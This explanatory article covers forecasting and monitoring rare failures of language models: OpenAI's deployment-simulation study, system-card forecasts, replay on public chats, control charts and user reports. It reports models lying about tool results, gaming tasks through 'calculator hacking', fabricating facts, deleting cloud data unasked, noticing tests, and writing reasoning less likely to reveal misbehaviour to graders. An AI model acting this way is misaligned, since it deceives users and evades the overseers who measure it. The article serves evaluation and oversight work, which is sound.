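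All these methods also need someone to define the failure first, as a sentence, a keyword, a failed code check or a toxicity score. They could not have forecast that GPT-5.1 would use its browser as a calculator before OpenAI noticed it doing so. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events developers have never observed are likely to become prominent in deployment.

Finally, for closed models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, only the developer has the access that most of these methods need. ALE requires the model's full token probabilities before and after safety training, and the best version of the weighted ensemble method requires the model's internal activity. Researchers can get all of this for open models such as Qwen and Llama. For closed models, they could still forecast the worst query by running each query repeatedly through the public product. But running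 10,000 queries 100 times each takes a million responses, and most queries with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would still never fail in their 100 runs.

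## Replaying real conversations and watching for change after release

The methods for failures too rare to appear in a test mostly work on one kind of failure at a time, often for a single prompt. For failures that occur at least a few times in 100,000 responses, a company with a popular product can more directly estimate how often a new model will fail in use by replaying past user conversations using that model. OpenAI published a study of this method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. The queries are real and come in roughly their true proportions, and the company can check the estimate after release.

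### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of failure and calculate the share of replies that fail. That share is the forecast.
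5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

Each reply counts equally in the forecast, so a conversation with 50 user messages has 50 times the influence of a conversation with one.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. An AI grader checked for 20 kinds of failure, of which 11 were types of unacceptable content, such as harassment, and nine were types of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had done. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models' releases. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose forecasts they fixed before looking at the real rates.

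None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual mistakes. The closest, "fabricated facts", counts replies that present something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. GPT-5.4 did this in 0.32% of real replies, but that figure excludes, for example, a wrong date if nothing in the reasoning indicates that it's wrong. OpenAI could use the same method to forecast factual errors if it had a good enough grader.

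Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests.

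### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 is off by that factor. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

OpenAI also tested whether the method could predict which failures would become more or less common. For nine types of unacceptable content, it compared deployment simulation with its usual tests on hard prompts. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of the nine types changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for the hard prompts.

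Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where those prompts produced a failure rate of zero for every model and so could not predict any change. Excluding extremist content, deployment simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7. On the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation got 8 right and the hard prompts got 9, so neither did much better than chance.

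A simpler rival is to assume that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that deployment simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but overall it did not. They scored each forecast p against the number of failures K found in N real replies:

**Penalty = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N**

The penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the observed rate. Deployment simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the predicted advantage). The table shows some of the forecasts in failures per 100,000 replies.

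| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |

The forecast in the first row did well, because assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase in lying about tools. The worst failure is in the third row, where calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator, first seen in GPT-5.1) was about 21 times as common as forecast. A developer who relied on that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had tripled.

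That one error does not explain the overall result. The penalty gives common failures more weight, and the gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled the loss on fabricated facts. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have nearly tied, with assuming no change slightly ahead.

In 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did. It came closer in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting the categories with large changes favours the simulation, because the old rate is then certain to be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

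The comparison with hard prompts also weakened after the researchers corrected their figures. Deployment simulation gave better estimates in 8 of 9 categories on the registered figures and in 6 of 9 on the corrected ones. The corrected result still has a p-value just under 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation.

### Where replay differs from real use

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the user messages were the same as in real use, so any consistent gap between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from the replay. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and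 they have since fixed it.

Such an error can persist across releases. The harassment forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were all a little over half the real rate. A steady bias like this matters less when a company compares two simulated models, because both estimates are too low by about the same factor. But any estimate of the number of users affected will also be too low by that factor.

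The sample also leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, other companies' products that use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the programming assistant Codex, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of all replies and had twice the error rate of the rest, the overall error rate would be 1.4 times the sample's, no matter how accurate the forecast was.

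Each replay covers only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so the new model never has to continue a conversation that it has led in a bad direction. This could help explain why replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot (emotional reliance) were three times as common as forecast, since dependence can build up over many messages. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because early experiments with several simulated turns did not improve the forecasts much.

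Tool use is harder to replay than text. A coding agent may delete a file or send a message, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, an AI judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. A basic simulator fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. A simulator with access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections fooled it 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, though a better judge might still find differences.

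Finally, the method can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Even a million replies would contain only about five examples of a failure that rare.

### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

The GPT-5.6 system card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 86,000 per billion turns. If the forecast is off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the number would be between about 57,000 and 129,000. The forecast covers what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act on it, so users may see fewer violations.

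OpenAI measured the same failure at a rate of 63 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. It then changed its method, so the drop does not show how much the models improved. In the card, OpenAI makes a fairer comparison by simulating both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same kind of traffic.

OpenAI used Fisher's exact test to decide which differences were real. The test calculates how often chance alone would divide the two models' combined failures at least as unevenly as observed. OpenAI counted a difference as significant if this probability was below 10%, and said it had not corrected for testing many categories at once. With 20 independent categories and no real changes, a 10% threshold would produce about two false alarms on average, and at least one 88% of the time. The simplest correction would lower the threshold to 0.5% for each category.

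Whether a test can detect the forecast rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% depends on how many conversations are replayed. If OpenAI had replayed 100,000 conversations with each model, it would have found about 50 failures from one and 70 from the other. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, so the rise would pass the 10% threshold but not the corrected one. With 300,000 conversations for each model, it would pass both.

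A difference that fails the test may also be real. With 100,000 conversations for each model, a doubling of harassment from 8.6 to 17.2 per 100,000 would pass even the 10% threshold less than half the time. Reading "no significant change" as "no change" is therefore risky for the rarer failures.

OpenAI checked the quality of its replay by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error factor was 1.2 for unacceptable content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But it couldn't check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because the method had changed too much since their publication. A company that keeps improving its method can end up never testing a published forecast. It could avoid this by running the old version alongside the new one until the old version's forecasts can be checked.

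In its sections on model safety and alignment, the contents list of the GPT-6 Astra card includes a simulation of Codex tasks by OpenAI employees but no forecast for ChatGPT traffic. A grader flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. On the same 54,218 tasks, it flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In an appendix added later that month, OpenAI reports 42 flags for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 tasks.

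| New model | Flags | Flags for GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction | 95% interval, if flags are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 73 | 53% | 30% to 69% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 42 | 66 | 36% | 6% to 57% |

Both reductions are probably larger than chance would produce. The Astra result is less reassuring, though, because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, the reduction was still about 57%, but this check can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

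The other problem is that the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. The fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be partly due to the grader missing more misbehaviour. People could test this by checking a sample of unflagged tasks for harmful actions without relying on the reasoning.

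The earlier simulation of employees' coding sessions indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real sessions. It warns that neither result directly measures safety for outside customers, who use the models differently.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Researchers outside OpenAI do not have its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users let researchers publish their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these chats.

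Estimates based on WildChat, a public set of chats, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a category 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore use public chats to tell whether a failure rate is closer to 10 or 100 per 100,000, but not to verify that a new model is 20% safer.

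Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error factor for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that outside auditors can estimate many of these rates from the replies alone.

WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, since its users had chosen to talk to ChatGPT. It also provides little evidence about agents that use many tools. Its main advantage is that anyone can give the same 100,000 conversations to models from several companies and grade all the replies the same way. But only the companies can measure their models' real rates, which an outsider would need in order to tell how far off the estimates were.

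### Control charts

A forecast doesn't help if the failure rate changes after the release. OpenAI's check of GPT-5.4 used conversations from the second and third weeks after its release, and the study team didn't look at the results until almost four weeks after that. This was reasonable for a research study, but a company that wants to catch a new problem quickly has to measure continuously.

Factories do this with control charts, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The simplest kind plots the number of failures found in each period, such as a day, against limits based on the usual number. If failures occur independently and the daily average is c, the standard deviation is √c, and the usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

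**Limits = c ± 3√c**

Suppose a company grades the same number of random responses every day and normally finds 10 failures. The upper limit is 10 + 3√10, or about 19.5, so a day with 20 or more failures sets off an alarm. The lower limit is about 0.5, so a day with no failures also sets off an alarm. That may be good news, or it may mean the grader has stopped working.

If the failure rate doubles, the count crosses the upper limit on about half of days, and the company will usually know within two days. Smaller increases take much longer to show up. A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, finds them sooner by adding up small excesses from day to day. For a count of x on a given day, the running total S changes like this:

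**New S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − k)**

The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count the company wants to detect. With k at 12.5, only counts of 13 or more raise the total, S. Suppose an alarm sounds when S exceeds 10, and the counts over five days are 14, 17, 13, 16 and 15. S is then 1.5, 6, 6.5, 10 and 12.5, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day. None of the five counts crosses the limit of 19.5.

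| True average failures a day | Days that cross 19.5 | Average wait for an alarm, daily counts | Average wait for an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (normal) | 0.3% | 290 days | about a year |
| 12 | 2% | 47 days | about 25 days |
| 15 | 12% | 8 days | about 5 days |
| 20 | 53% | 2 days | about 2 days |

Every alarm in the first row is false. The cumulative sum chart therefore finds moderate increases faster without more false alarms, although it is harder to explain to someone who hasn't seen one.

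Daily counts are a poor choice for very rare failures, since most days have none. A company can instead chart the number of graded responses between one failure and the next. If one response in 100,000 normally fails, a gap of under 1,000 responses occurs by chance about 1% of the time. A single gap is weak evidence, because even after a tenfold increase in the failure rate, only about 10% of gaps are that short. Adding up several gaps gives much stronger evidence. At the normal failure rate, four consecutive gaps total less than 82,000 responses about 1% of the time, but after a tenfold increase they do so 96% of the time.

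### Setting limits for an AI system

The rarer a failure is, the more responses a company has to grade to find it. To find 10 harassment violations a day at the forecast rate of 8.6 per 100,000, OpenAI would have to grade about 116,000 random responses daily, which is feasible with an AI grader but not with people. The grader's false positives won't cause extra alarms if their rate stays the same, but they will make a real increase harder to detect. Changing the grader will shift the chart even if the model stays the same.

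The standard limits also assume that the underlying rate is steady, but OpenAI's data suggest that it isn't. Williams and colleagues found large swings in weekly failure rates within the life of a single model. In the typical category, these swings were larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions and shifts in what people asked about may have contributed to the swings.

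Extra variation makes false alarms much more common. A daily failure count that averages 10 reaches 20 on roughly one day in 290 if failures are independent, but on one day in 12 if its standard deviation is twice as large. A company can set wider limits based on the variation it has seen, but it should first look for the causes. If its baseline includes weeks when something went wrong, the limits will be too wide to catch the same problem again.

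A single chart of all failures can hide a serious change in one kind of failure. Suppose a company normally finds 1,000 failures a day, 20 of them in health answers, and the chart's upper limit is about 1,095. If health failures triple to 60, the total rises only to 1,040, which is too few to trigger an alert. A separate chart for health failures, with a limit of about 33, would almost certainly show the increase on the first day.

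Separate charts produce more false alarms, for the same reason that testing many categories does. Twenty daily charts that each give one false alarm in 290 days will together give one about every two weeks. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads someone to read the flagged responses, but too high if it automatically withdraws the model.

### User reports

Users also tell companies about bad responses, through feedback buttons or complaints. These reports arrive quickly, cost little to collect and can reveal problems that no grader was looking for. But their number depends on more than the failure rate:

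**Expected reports = failures × share that users notice × share of those that they report**

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers a day. If users notice 20% of them and report 1% of the ones they notice, the company gets 20 reports. If a newspaper story about chatbot errors doubles the share they report, the company gets 40, well above the upper control limit of about 33, although the chatbot is no worse. If a new model's mistakes are more convincing and users notice only 10% of them, reports fall to 10 and the model looks better. If that model also makes twice as many mistakes, the company still gets 20 reports and sees no change.

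Users are least likely to report failures they can't see. Few people would have had reason to complain about calculator hacking, for example, because it looked like an ordinary search. Users also have little reason to complain about a response that invents a tool's output or gives a plausible but wrong drug dose. Reports are more complete for obvious failures, such as insults or advice to eat rocks.

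A sudden rise in reports about one subject is still worth investigating. The company can draw a random sample of responses on that subject and grade them, whether or not anyone complained. If the failure rate in that sample has risen, the problem is real. If it hasn't, the rise in reports probably came from a change in what users notice or report, or from a kind of failure the grader misses. Reading the reports can help distinguish these explanations.
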